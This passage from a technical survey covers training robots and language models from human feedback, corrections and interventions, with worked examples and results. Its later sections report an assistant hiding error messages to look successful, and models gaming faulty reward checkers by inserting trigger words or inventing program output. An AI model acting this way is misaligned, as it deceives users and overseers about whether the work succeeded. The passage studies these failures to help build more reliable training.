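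People also react too slowly to judge each action of a fast system separately. TAMER therefore spreads each signal over the recent actions according to how likely the trainer was to be reacting to each one. In one of Knox and Stone's tests, Mountain Car, a simulated car rocks back and forth to get up a hill and chooses an action about every 0.15 seconds. They assumed that the trainer's delay was between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds, with every value equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, that action gets no credit because it began only 0.15 seconds ago, which is less than the minimum delay. The action before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each.

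TAMER makes no update when the trainer is silent, since they may have looked away or may be satisfied and have stopped training.

Though dated, the 2009 scores show a trade-off between learning speed and final performance. In Tetris, programs trained with TAMER cleared about 66 lines per game by their third game, when the other methods had cleared at most five. But after thousands of games, the best of those methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines.

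### COACH

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as a system improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same action differently depending on the learner's earlier behavior. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to take the shortest path to a goal without crossing certain squares. In the first two runs, the dog was bad, alright or good at this, depending on which group the trainer was in. In the third run, it took the "alright" path for every group, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest.

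The first step of that third run was the same for every group, but it was an improvement only for the bad dog. On a scale from −50 to 50, people who had seen the bad dog rated the step +9.8 on average, those who had seen the alright dog rated it −18.3, and those who had seen the good dog rated it −10.8.

MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret the signal as an estimate of the advantage,

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s),

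where Q(s,a) is the expected total reward if the system takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy, and V(s) is the expected total if it follows the current policy from the start. Once the system almost always chooses an action, that action's advantage is close to zero. This fits the observation that trainers praise a skill less as the learner masters it.

Their algorithm, COACH, replaces the reward in the policy gradient with the trainer's signal. If the signals equal the advantage, the updates lead to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can still behave suboptimally, whether the signals express an advantage, a reward or the trainer's preferred policy. They proved that a modified version converges for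 all three kinds of signal.

TAMER and COACH respond differently when a trainer starts giving less praise for a skill the robot has learned. Suppose the delivery robot has learned to wait when someone is standing in a doorway. The trainer used to give +4 for waiting, so TAMER predicts 4 for it. It predicts 2 for driving on, which earned praise in similar places with nobody in the way. Once the robot waits reliably, the trainer gives only +1 for waiting. If each update removes half of the error, the prediction for waiting falls to 2.5 after one such signal and to 1.75 after two. The robot then drives on, although the trainer has always praised it for waiting there. A single −1 would correct this, but only after the robot had driven at someone.

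With COACH, any praise strengthens the action, whereas weaker praise makes TAMER unlearn the skill. If a COACH policy has one adjustable number, as in the writing assistant, and waits 90% of the time, two signals of +1 with a step size of 1 raise the probability of waiting to 91% and then 92%. If the trainer stops giving signals, neither method changes anything, because TAMER ignores silence and the COACH update is zero.

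MacGlashan and colleagues produced the same failure on a real robot, which stopped waiting after it received a smaller reward for waiting than it had before. In their 2017 experiment, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned three. One of the researchers did the training, so the results don't show how well COACH works with ordinary users.

COACH can also reward a whole sequence of actions. It applies each signal to the action taken about 0.2 seconds earlier and, in decreasing amounts, to the actions before it. In the robot experiment, the effect of ordinary praise halved with every half-second further back, while the effect of a special +4 signal took almost four minutes to halve. The trainer could therefore use a ball to lead the robot to its target and then reward everything the robot had done on the way.

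Signals interpreted as advantages go out of date. Praise for a mediocre action is right only while the system usually does something worse, so training on last month's signals may reinforce the wrong actions. Designers can reduce confusion by telling supervisors whether to judge against a fixed standard or the system's usual behaviour.

### How imitation errors compound

Demonstrations don't require the designers to interpret praise, but they often don't show how to recover from mistakes. A supervisor who drives a robot well along a corridor keeps it in the middle, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get away from a wall. If the trained policy drifts towards one, it hasn't learned how to handle the situation and is more likely to make another mistake.

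Suppose a task has 100 steps and the policy makes the wrong choice 1% of the time in situations that arise when the supervisor is driving. If mistakes had no further effects, the robot would average one wrong step per run. But if it never recovers from its first mistake and gets every later step wrong, it averages 37 wrong steps per run. For a 50-step task, the average is 11, so doubling the length more than triples the number of wrong steps.

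*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the general bound. If the loss at each step is between 0 and 1, a policy that imitates the supervisor with error rate ε has a total loss over T steps at most T²ε higher than the supervisor's. The bound grows with the square of T because a longer task has more chances for a mistake and more steps that each mistake can affect. In this example T²ε is 100, which is the loss from getting every step wrong, so the bound guarantees nothing. It can't be improved in general, because in some tasks the extra loss does grow with the square of the length.

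### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' solution is to collect labels in the situations that the policy itself gets into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The supervisor does the task, and the system trains a first policy to imitate them.
2. The policy does the task, and the system records the situations it gets into.
3. The supervisor labels each of these situations with the action they would have taken.
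4. The system adds the new labels to all the earlier data and trains the next policy on the whole collection.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4, then keeps the policy that performs best in a separate test.

If the robot drifts towards a wall in step 2, the supervisor's labels show how to steer away, and the next policy learns from them. The supervisor can also control some randomly chosen steps in the early rounds, so that a poor first policy doesn't spend all its time in situations that a better one would avoid.

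Under certain assumptions, the extra cost is now at most uTε plus a constant, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor acts from then on, and ε is the lowest error rate any single policy could achieve across all the situations collected during training. In the 100-step task with a 1% error rate, uTε is 1 if a mistake affects only one step, and 5 if it takes five steps to recover. But if one mistake can ruin the whole run, as when the robot falls down the stairs, u can be as high as 100 and the bound is no better than before.

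The proof uses regret. Each round of DAgger counts as one decision, and the loss for that round is how often the new policy disagrees with the supervisor in the situations it gets into. If the average regret goes to zero, the average loss over the rounds approaches ε or less. At least one policy must do as well as the average, so at least one has an error rate close to ε or lower in the situations it gets into.

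This argument holds only if the learner's average regret goes to zero. Retraining on all the data achieves this if the loss function is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), but the loss of a large neural network usually isn't. The number of rounds also has to grow roughly in proportion to uT, with plenty of data in each. The error rate may be higher than in plain imitation, because situations close to a wall are harder. If it rises from 1% to 3%, the bound for u = 1 rises from 1 to 3, which is still far below 100.

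The original experiments show the difference between DAgger and plain imitation. In a kart-racing game, plain imitation didn't improve with more laps from a human expert, because the laps were all much alike. After 15 rounds, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle, so the plain imitator never saw how to get past one from close up and often got stuck.

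### Taking over instead of labelling

DAgger requires a label in every situation, which came to about 1,000 labels per round in the kart game. People are also worse at choosing actions when they aren't in control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, explain that a driver relies on seeing how the car responds, and loses that feedback if turning the wheel does nothing. If control switches back and forth between the driver and the policy, the car seems to respond late, and the driver may overcorrect.

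In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives until the supervisor judges that it has become unsafe. The supervisor then takes over, drives back to safety and returns control to the policy. The system adds only the supervisor's actions from these interventions to the training data, then retrains the policy as in DAgger.

Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The policy trained with HG-DAgger had no collisions and never left the road. The one trained with DAgger had one collision and left the road once, and the one trained with plain imitation had one collision and left the road six times. These results are also old now, and they came from too little driving to be statistically reliable, as the researchers acknowledge.

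The supervisor gives fewer labels this way and has full control while giving them. But the learner gets no labels in the situations where the supervisor left it alone, so DAgger's guarantee doesn't apply. Safety during training also depends on the supervisor reacting quickly, which is even harder if one person has to watch several robots. Kelly and colleagues rule the method out for tasks where people can't recognise danger and react in time.

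### What an intervention means

*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a supervisor's intervention means that the robot's last action was wrong and that the supervisor's next action is right. Eight people supervised a simulated robot on three tasks, and the study used a separately trained policy to estimate how good each action was. By this measure, the robot's actions just before an intervention were hardly worse than its actions at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had made no progress for a while, so a method that penalises only the last action will often penalise the wrong one.

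The supervisors' corrections were also worse than full demonstrations, and they often differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. The correction and the robot's behavior could both be reasonable. For example, a supervisor may grasp an object from the left while the robot has been learning to grasp it from the right. A policy that imitates such corrections has to mix two incompatible strategies.

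Q-OIL therefore uses corrections as suggestions about what to explore. It gives a small bonus reward to each action the supervisor takes, but long-term value depends on success at the task. Without a safeguard, the bonus would also raise the value of the mistake that came before the correction, because reinforcement learning values an action partly by the situation it leads to. The robot could then learn to make the mistake. To prevent this, Q-OIL keeps a separate estimate of value without the bonus and uses it to judge the situation each action leads to. When the researchers removed this separation, performance fell as the bonus grew.

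In simulation, with four people intervening, Q-OIL did better than HG-DAgger and the other methods tested. A two-armed robot using Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, but never succeeded with the strongest alternative. The tests were small and involved only tabletop tasks.

Many researchers use simulated supervisors because human ones are slow and expensive. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that this can give misleading results. A simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking of six learning methods as real people did, while one that reacted to single bad actions produced a ranking less like theirs. However, they had tuned their simulated supervisor on data from real people, and they ranked only six methods.

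Robots also learn less well when the supervisor intervenes late. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) observes that if a supervisor takes over just before a robot hits a tree, the robot may learn how to avoid trees at the last moment but not how to stay on its path. The researchers trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger, using a program as the supervisor and the same amount of data for each level of delay. The average reward was 4,165 with prompt interventions, 3,714 with a moderate delay and 3,343 with a long one.

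When a supervisor intervenes, it is also hard to tell which earlier action was at fault. Treating every step shortly before an intervention as bad would penalise many harmless actions. Zhu and colleagues instead ask the supervisor to grade how late each intervention was on a four-point scale, from stepping in after a minor slip to stepping in too late to prevent a failure. Their system uses these grades to estimate how bad each action was, by comparing stretches of driving that led to an intervention with those that didn't. In a simulated highway test with human supervisors, 34% of its runs ended in a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The rate was 58% with less accurate grades, and the advantage was small at a busy intersection (40% against 45%).

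The absence of an intervention may also be informative. HG-DAgger does not use it, but Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, argue that a supervisor's decision not to step in is evidence about the quality of the robot's action, and they use it to learn from only a handful of interventions. However, a supervisor may do nothing for other reasons. While collecting their data, Zhu and colleagues saw supervisors fail to react in time, or notice a mistake and wait to see whether the system would recover by itself. Supervisors may also pay less attention as the system improves and they trust it more. Designers who want to treat the lack of an intervention as approval therefore need some evidence that the supervisor was watching.

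## Deciding when a human supervisor should step in

One person can watch a single delivery robot closely, but a hospital may run twenty. Suppose each robot needs help about once every ten minutes and each problem takes about a minute to fix. One person could look after ten robots if the problems were evenly spaced, but they come at irregular times, and some arrive while the supervisor is busy with another robot. If the gaps between problems and the repair times both follow exponential distributions, a robot that needs help has to wait 35% of the time when there are five robots and 73% of the time when there are ten. The average wait rises from 28 seconds to 1 minute 44 seconds.

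A robot stuck behind a closed door can wait for a supervisor to respond, but one rolling towards a staircase can't. The number of robots one person can supervise therefore depends on whether a robot can stop safely and ask for help. In HG-DAgger, the supervisor decides when to take over, so they have to watch all the time. If the robot asks for help instead, the supervisor can do other work between requests, but the robot gets help only with the problems it detects.

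### One person beside one robot

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu et al., 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that trains a robot on one task at a time. Training starts with 20 to 30 human demonstrations. The robot then practises, and a person takes over with a hand controller when it needs correcting. The reward is 1 if a trained classifier classifies the attempt as successful and 0 otherwise. After 1 to 2.5 hours, the robots succeeded almost every time on most of the tasks, which included assembling parts of a computer and flipping an object in a pan. On average, they succeeded twice as often and worked 1.8 times as fast as robots trained by imitation learning with the same amount of human data.

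*ReF-HIL* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a successor on five tasks, and it reached 90% success after 18 to 63 minutes of training. The system distinguishes a brief correction, after which the robot continues by itself, from a takeover, in which the person finishes the task. After either intervention, it ranks up to ten of the robot's preceding actions below a reference action learned from successful human runs. Only a takeover adds to those runs, because a brief correction doesn't show how to complete the task. The Q-OIL experiments suggest that this ranking may sometimes penalise harmless actions.

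It is reasonable for one person to spend an hour teaching a robot one factory task, but the hours add up when many robots do many tasks and each robot needs its own supervisor.

### Sixteen robots with one policy

In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a single policy on 16 two-armed robots at once. The policy was a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Four robots did four of the eight tasks, all of which involved restocking grocery shelves, fridges or freezers. The other twelve made tea, juice or cocktails, or packed shoes into a box. These longer tasks took three to five minutes and had five to eight steps each.

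The robots worked by themselves until a person judged that one needed correcting. The system saved the robot's and the person's actions in the same data store and labeled both with the outcome of the whole attempt, 1 for success and 0 for failure. Each training batch drew about half of its examples from this store and half from older data. The robots received an updated policy every 50 training steps.

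A single label at the end of a five-minute attempt says little about which movement mattered, so the system has to work backwards. It divides an attempt into one-second pieces and trains a second network, the critic, to predict the eventual reward after each piece. The training target for a piece is

reward during the piece + 0.997 × value of the situation that follows.

The last second of a successful attempt has a target of 1. Once the critic has learned the value of the final situation, the second before it has a target close to 0.997, and the targets keep shrinking in this way back to the start. If success is certain but five minutes away, the value is about 0.41. A clumsy pour that usually leads to failure gets a much lower value, even though nobody labelled the pour. The system then adjusts the policy towards actions with higher critic values, while keeping it fairly close to the original.

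The value of a situation depends on what the robot does next, and the stored data contain both good and bad actions. Suppose the data include ten actions from similar situations, and the critic scores seven of them 0.2 and three 0.8. The average is 0.38, which undervalues the situation if the robot can learn to choose the better actions. Wang and colleagues therefore learn the whole distribution of scores and use a high percentile as the value. In this example, the 90th percentile is 0.8. When the scores are widely spread, the system uses a lower percentile to avoid overestimating the value. Replacing the distribution with a single-number estimate reduced the final score on the long tasks from 0.91 to 0.78.

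The online training lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of data. The table compares the result with the same method before online training and with three alternatives. RECAP is an earlier method that trains the policy to tell better actions from worse ones, here using two rounds of the robots' own attempts.

| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating demonstrations | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
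| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before online training | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after online training | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Wang and colleagues call the last figure an average success rate of 95%, but it combines two measures. The grocery scores are the share of attempts that succeeded. On the long tasks, evaluators gave each step 1 point for a clean success, half a point if it needed a retry or had a minor flaw, and 0 if it failed. A score of 0.91 could mean that every attempt was completed but 18% of the steps earned only half a point. If instead 9% of the steps failed independently, only about half of the eight-step attempts would have succeeded at every step.

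The four hours also exclude most of the human work. The older data came to 652.5 hours, and people had demonstrated tasks or deliberately explored failures in about 525 of them. That is almost nine times the amount of data collected in the online stage.

The contribution of the live interventions is unclear because Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the 60 hours people controlled, and they didn't run the system without interventions. HG-DAgger, which only imitated a similar amount of online data, including interventions, raised the shoe-packing score from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowered the tea score from 0.64 to 0.60. The new method's larger gains therefore probably come mostly from learning from success and failure, though it also had older data on failures that HG-DAgger did not use.

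Giving rescued attempts the same label as unaided ones can also reinforce the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. Q-OIL's bonus for corrections carried the same risk. *ReF-HIL* ranks earlier actions to try to prevent this.

### Ninety-six robots without new corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tested whether robots can keep improving after people stop correcting them. Policies trained to imitate human demonstrations had an average success rate of 36.3% across five tabletop tasks. HG-DAgger, with people intervening on many robots, raised the average to 81.0%. The robots then learned only from their own attempts, and the average reached 97.3%. Each policy had 120 test attempts per task, on two robots that had not supplied any training data.

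The method imitates successful attempts and uses failures to decide which parts to train on more often. When an attempt fails, the system takes about three seconds of images and joint positions from just before the end. It searches the fleet's successful attempts for the ten most similar stretches, adds a second on either side, and gives them more weight in training. If one robot drops a phone while putting it into a box, the policy trains more on other robots' successful placements.

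The improvement depended on this selection. In a test with 16 robots on the longest task, packing a phone and its accessories, the starting policy succeeded 79.2% of the time. Training with the search raised the success rate to 86.7%, but training on the policy's own successful attempts, sampled evenly, lowered it to 64.2%.

Fleet size also mattered. Each robot practised for the same length of time, so larger fleets collected more data. With eight robots, the method fell below its starting point on phone packing and stool assembly. With 96 robots, it reached 98.3% on phone packing. HG-DAgger also improved at first as the fleet grew, but its results then levelled off on two tasks and declined on a third. *Learning from Fleet Experience* suggests that this may be partly because people can monitor and correct only a limited number of robots.

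The quality of the corrections may also limit the policy trained on human interventions. Six people who did the tasks by remote control succeeded about 81% of the time on average, almost the same as that policy. A policy that imitates people is unlikely to become much more reliable than they are, but one that imitates only successful attempts can.

These results suggest that corrections are most useful early, when the robot rarely succeeds and has little of its own to learn from. *Value as Memory* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) follows the same order, training robots on demonstrations, then on attempts with human interventions, and finally on success labels without new corrections. On three tasks, success rates ended 32.8 percentage points higher than with the same amount of training on data collected beforehand. That comparison tests online training as a whole, so it doesn't show when corrections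 should stop.

The 96 robots still needed many people to label each attempt, reset the scene and watch for danger. In one run of almost eight hours, the fleet completed about 24 attempts a minute, so operators had to label an attempt and reset a scene every 2.5 seconds. If doing both took half a minute, that work alone would keep 12 people busy. On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were working at any moment outside the lunch break. Labelling and resetting take less skill than correcting a robot's movements, but the work grows with the fleet unless it is automated.

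The results in *Learning from Fleet Experience* don't show that corrections add nothing once a policy is fairly good. Its method did better on every task than two others that continued to use corrections, but one of those trained on a single robot and the other had only one round of training. A clean test would run the same method on the same fleet with and without corrections. The results also don't support leaving a robot alone where a failure could injure someone, because a failed attempt at packing a phone requires little more than a reset.

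### Who should start the request

A system can also ration a supervisor's time by deciding when to ask for help. *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) proposes a method called SPARQ. It asks for help when performance drops by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for a set number of steps, but only if part of its budget for requests remains and enough time has passed since the last one.

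They tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube, with a program acting as the supervisor. Without help, the robot succeeded 61% of the time. It reached 100% with SPARQ, constant requests and random requests. Constant requests used 26.6% of the budget, SPARQ 13.2% and random requests 12.6%. SPARQ therefore halved the help used compared with constant requests, but had no advantage over random ones. Even after a small penalty for each request, constant requests gave the highest average return.

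Muraleedharan and J H explain that the task was so simple that help was useful at almost any time, and they expect a clearer benefit on harder tasks. They argue that SPARQ's steady rate of requests would tire people less, but their experiment had no human participants. They also suggest ending all requests once the success rate has stayed above a threshold for some time. A rule based on progress is further limited in live use because it reacts after performance has suffered and can't identify a dangerous action in advance.

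*A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues, 2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment in which 44 people sorted crates beside a robot and judged, with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, whether it kept enough distance from others. The system asked 21 of them for this judgment after every third crate the robot carried away, while the other 23 opened the question whenever they wanted.

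People who were prompted gave an average of 9.2 ratings each, compared with 5.2 for those who chose when to rate. The researchers found no credible difference in mental workload or time spent per rating. But 93% of the prompted ratings were positive, compared with 78% of the unprompted ones, and the prompted ratings matched how safe people said they had felt much less closely. Someone who felt uneasy when the robot passed close by might have felt fine by the time the prompt appeared a minute later.

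The prompts came right after the robot finished a delivery, which may have encouraged favourable answers. The robot also stopped automatically before any collision, so people could reasonably say the distance had been "sufficient". Coroiu and colleagues excluded four more people who gave no ratings at all, and a system that relies on volunteers would learn nothing from such people. They didn't train a robot on the ratings, so the experiment can't show which set would produce a better policy. A sensible design would let people report a problem at any moment and add a few prompts at random times to find out what people who don't volunteer feedback think.

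### Scarce expert comments on language models

Language models can write far more than experts have time to read. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) studied two tasks whose results can't be checked automatically: writing 1,000-word stories and planning experiments in AI alignment research. They used a stronger model, Claude Opus, in place of the human expert.

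Their method trains the writing model against a proxy reward, a score from a smaller model that has learned to judge like the expert. Each round works as follows:

1. The expert comments on a sample of the writer's current answers and scores them.
2. The proxy learns from these judgments, either through instructions in its prompt or through fine-tuning.
3. The writer trains by reinforcement learning to raise the proxy's score.
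4. Training stops, and the expert judges fresh answers to update the proxy for the next round.

The stop is necessary because of over-optimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while the expert's starts to fall. When the proxy was not updated, this happened within a few hundred training steps. Ye and Benton found the damage hard to reverse, so for proxies that relied on a prompt, they had the expert score 100 answers every 50 steps and updated the proxy if the expert's score had fallen by more than one standard deviation. Fine-tuned proxies were more robust, and Ye and Benton updated them at fixed intervals.

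The table shows how much of the possible improvement each method achieved, where 100% is the improvement when the expert scores every training answer. "Fewer" compares the number of expert judgments each method used with the number needed to score every answer.

| Source of the reward | Stories, Qwen3-8B | Research plans, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy without expert comments | 8% | 39% |
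| Proxy with a rubric based on the comments | 35%, 50 times fewer | 35%, 30 times fewer |
| Proxy fine-tuned on the comments | About 80%, up to 20 times fewer | 100%, 10 times fewer |

With a third of the full set, fine-tuning also reached 100% on the stories. The rubric didn't help Haiku, which was already a better judge without one. The written comments mattered more than the scores. A proxy trained only on scores led to over-optimisation within 200 steps in every round, whereas one trained only on comments did as well as one trained on both.

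Ye and Benton also tried to choose the most informative answers for the expert, either those on which the proxy's repeated scores varied most or those on which it disagreed most with the expert. Neither rule beat random selection. They tested this only for proxies that learned from a few examples in the prompt, where chance differences between prompts were larger than any effect of the selection.

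A twentieth of the judgments is far fewer, but may still be too many for human experts. Scoring the stories in full took roughly 150,000 judgments, so a twentieth is about 7,500, which would take 1,250 hours at ten minutes per story. A human expert would also be less consistent than a model over that time.

Easier questions can reduce the effort for people who aren't experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (Zhou, Xi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that turns a vague request for a website into a series of multiple-choice and ranking questions, with "don't know" and "don't care" as possible answers. With GPT-5, the resulting specifications met 67% of the intended requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The users in this comparison were simulated, but the two extra options are still useful because they keep guesses from being recorded as preferences.

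### A worked budget

Suppose a hospital's robots make 10,000 decisions a day, and one supervisor can review 200 of them before the robots act. At two minutes each, the reviews take 6 hours 40 minutes. The hospital measures how bad a mistake is in minutes of staff time, and the supervisor catches every mistake in the decisions they review.

| Situation | Decisions a day | Chance of a mistake | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss a day |
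|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open corridor | 9,000 | 1% | 1 minute | 90 minutes |
| Cluttered room | 800 | 30% | 2 minutes | 480 minutes |
| Near stairs | 200 | 5% | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |

Random requests for help occur mostly in the corridor. Uncertainty-based requests occur in the cluttered rooms, where the robot is least sure of the right action. Risk-based requests occur near the stairs, where the chance of a mistake multiplied by the harm it would cause is highest.

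| Rule | Reviews in corridor, rooms and near stairs | Mistakes prevented | Staff time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 180, 16 and 4 | 7 | 31 minutes |
| Uncertainty-based | 0, 200 and 0 | 60 | 120 minutes |
| Risk-based | 0, 0 and 200 | 10 | 1,000 minutes |

Requesting help at random works poorly here, although it did as well as more sophisticated rules in the experiments with SPARQ and with Ye and Benton's proxies. In SPARQ's test, help was useful almost anywhere, whereas here the likelihood and severity of mistakes vary greatly between situations.

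The reviews take 400 minutes a day, so only the risk-based rule immediately saves more time than it uses. But the uncertainty-based rule provides six times as many corrections to learn from. If ten days of these corrections halved the mistakes in cluttered rooms, the hospital would save 240 minutes a day from then on. The ten days would use roughly 3,000 minutes more than they saved, which the hospital would recover in about two weeks.

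The risk-based rule works only if the estimates are right. Suppose the robots estimate the chance of a mistake near stairs at 0.1% when it is really 5%. The expected loss per decision then appears to be 0.1 minutes near stairs and 0.6 in a cluttered room, so all 200 requests go to the rooms. Nobody reviews the decisions near stairs, so the bad estimate goes unnoticed, much as the bank in the earlier example never learned about the applicants it refused. If the hospital reserves 20 requests for randomly chosen decisions near stairs, the supervisor will find about one mistake a day there, and the total saving will rise from 120 to 208 minutes even before anyone corrects the estimate.

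If a fall could injure someone, the robots should not go near the stairs without a person in control, however much staff time that takes. If only the robot and its load are at risk, the hospital can use staff time to decide when the robots should stop asking for reviews. A review takes two minutes and a mistake takes up 100 minutes of staff time, so reviews save time only while the chance of a mistake is above 2%. If the supervisor finds no mistakes in 149 randomly chosen decisions near stairs, the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 2% and switch to occasional checks. The count has to start again whenever an update changes how the robots behave near stairs.

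## Keeping wrong and false feedback out of training

The hospital's supervisor caught every mistake in the decisions they reviewed, but real supervisors and users get things wrong, and some users lie. A printer customer who presses the wrong button makes a random error. A customer who thanks the assistant out of politeness for a fix that didn't work makes a systematic error, because polite customers will do the same after other failures. A competitor who reports that a good fix failed is giving false feedback deliberately. The kind of error matters because collecting more feedback helps only with random errors.

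### Random error

Suppose a fix works for a share p of customers, and a share r of them press the wrong button whatever the result. The approval rate is then

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = r + (1 − 2r)p.

If fix A works 60% of the time, fix B works 50% of the time, and r is 0.2, the company sees approval rates of 56% and 50%. Random errors have multiplied the 10-point gap by 1 − 2r, leaving 6 points. The number of answers needed to detect a gap is inversely proportional to the gap's square, so the company needs about 1/(1 − 2r)² times as many answers, or 2.8 times as many here. By the earlier rule of thumb, that means about 1,100 answers per fix instead of 400. At r = 0.4 it would need 25 times as many as with perfect feedback, and at r = 0.5 no number would be enough, because both fixes would have an expected approval rate of 50%.

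People may also make one mistake more often than the other. If f is the chance that someone approves a failure and m is the chance that they reject a success, the gap is multiplied by J = 1 − f − m. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed how such errors affect a language model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. In their theory, wrong answers eventually die out if J is above zero, and feedback errors only slow this down. At zero the model drifts without improving, and below zero wrong answers take over. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python and deliberately corrupted its rewards, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

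Training has to stop at some point, though, so slower learning can also mean a worse final model. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards from software tests, answer checkers or models acting as judges. They report that Rad and colleagues' training ended with a score of 20.8 without errors, but with J at 0.3 it ended with 16.0 when most errors were rejected successes and 14.6 when most were approved failures.

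The survey also cites a Qwen model whose mathematics score rose from 5% to 72% with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. A Llama model collapsed when the rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions. The Qwen result may overstate how well models tolerate wrong rewards, because a related model gained 21 points on the same test from random rewards. That model may have already seen the problems.

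### Errors that more data cannot remove

Now suppose customers always approve a fix that works, but also approve 10% of A's failures and 40% of B's, perhaps because B comes with a nicer apology. Approval is then 60% + 4% = 64% for A and 50% + 20% = 70% for B. After about 1,000 answers per fix, the company would probably have a statistically significant result in favour of B, the worse fix, as could happen with the warmer goodbye in the earlier example. J is positive for both fixes (0.9 for A and 0.6 for B), but this doesn't prevent the mistake, because Rad and colleagues' theory assumes that all wrong answers share one error rate and all right answers share another.

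Errors like these often arise because people can't see the whole result. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, describe an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. A user who takes the lack of errors as a good sign will prefer a failed installation with hidden errors to one with visible errors. Lang and colleagues prove that when people see only part of what happened, standard training favours whatever looks best to them, even with unlimited comparisons.

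Paid raters make systematic errors too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that people who rated the harmfulness of text inconsistently were also more permissive, so their errors shift the average rather than cancelling out. In simulated panels of five raters, the majority verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent half of the raters.

Software that looks for feedback in conversations adds its own mistakes. Liu and colleagues labelled conversations message by message, then asked GPT-4o-mini to find the feedback in them. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out were not feedback. Newer models probably do better, but a company still needs to measure these errors on its own users' messages.

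Systematic errors do the most damage when the model can learn to trigger them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve sums with long decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and altered a correct checker so that it made specific kinds of mistakes. Random errors mostly delayed learning. So did a rule that rejected correct answers in a common format, because the models learned to avoid that format.

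Rules that accepted wrong answers were worse. In one test, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy stopped at 64%, compared with 86% for training with a correct checker. When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6% because the model had learned to write something like a Python program and then invent its output. Egashira and colleagues found that the checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes, since a model may rarely use a word until it starts to earn rewards for it. Users can cause the same problem if they approve of failures that come with an apology and the model learns to apologise.

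A company may not notice this from its training data. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the rewards and answers seen during training generally don't reveal which accepted answers are wrong. They propose auditing some of the answers and using the results to correct the update. In the printer example, phoning about 400 randomly chosen customers per fix would probably show that A is better.

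### A model that learned from its users every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when such errors accumulate over weeks, using 127 simulated runs of small language models. Each model worked on 30 tasks a day, and a judge decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. At night the system trained a LoRA adapter on the accepted attempts and recent earlier ones. Kongsilp compared several judges.

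Most runs used a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, which shopped for simulated users in WebShop, an online store built for research. The model started with a score of about 13 out of 100 on held-out tasks, mainly because it bought something in only 19% of them. It had little to learn besides how to finish a purchase. The table gives the average score for each judge, usually over five runs.

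| Judge | Simulated users | Score on day 14 | Longer runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True outcome | Plain | 63.2 | 61 after a year (one run) |
| User's verdict, read without error | Plain | 41.6 | |
| The model itself | Plain | 27.0 | |
| The model itself, with the user's words | Plain | 23.1 | 5 after a year |
| No learning | Plain | 14.2 | |
| Separate reader, version 1 | Plain | 39.7 | |
| Separate reader, version 2 | Realistic | 22.5 | |
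| Separate reader, version 3 | Realistic | 45.1 | 14.7 after 60 days |

For about a week, the models that judged their own work improved almost as fast as those with the true outcome, averaging 55 without the user's words and 45 with them. Then they got worse. Kongsilp tried four adapter designs, including some meant to protect earlier learning, and none stopped the decline.

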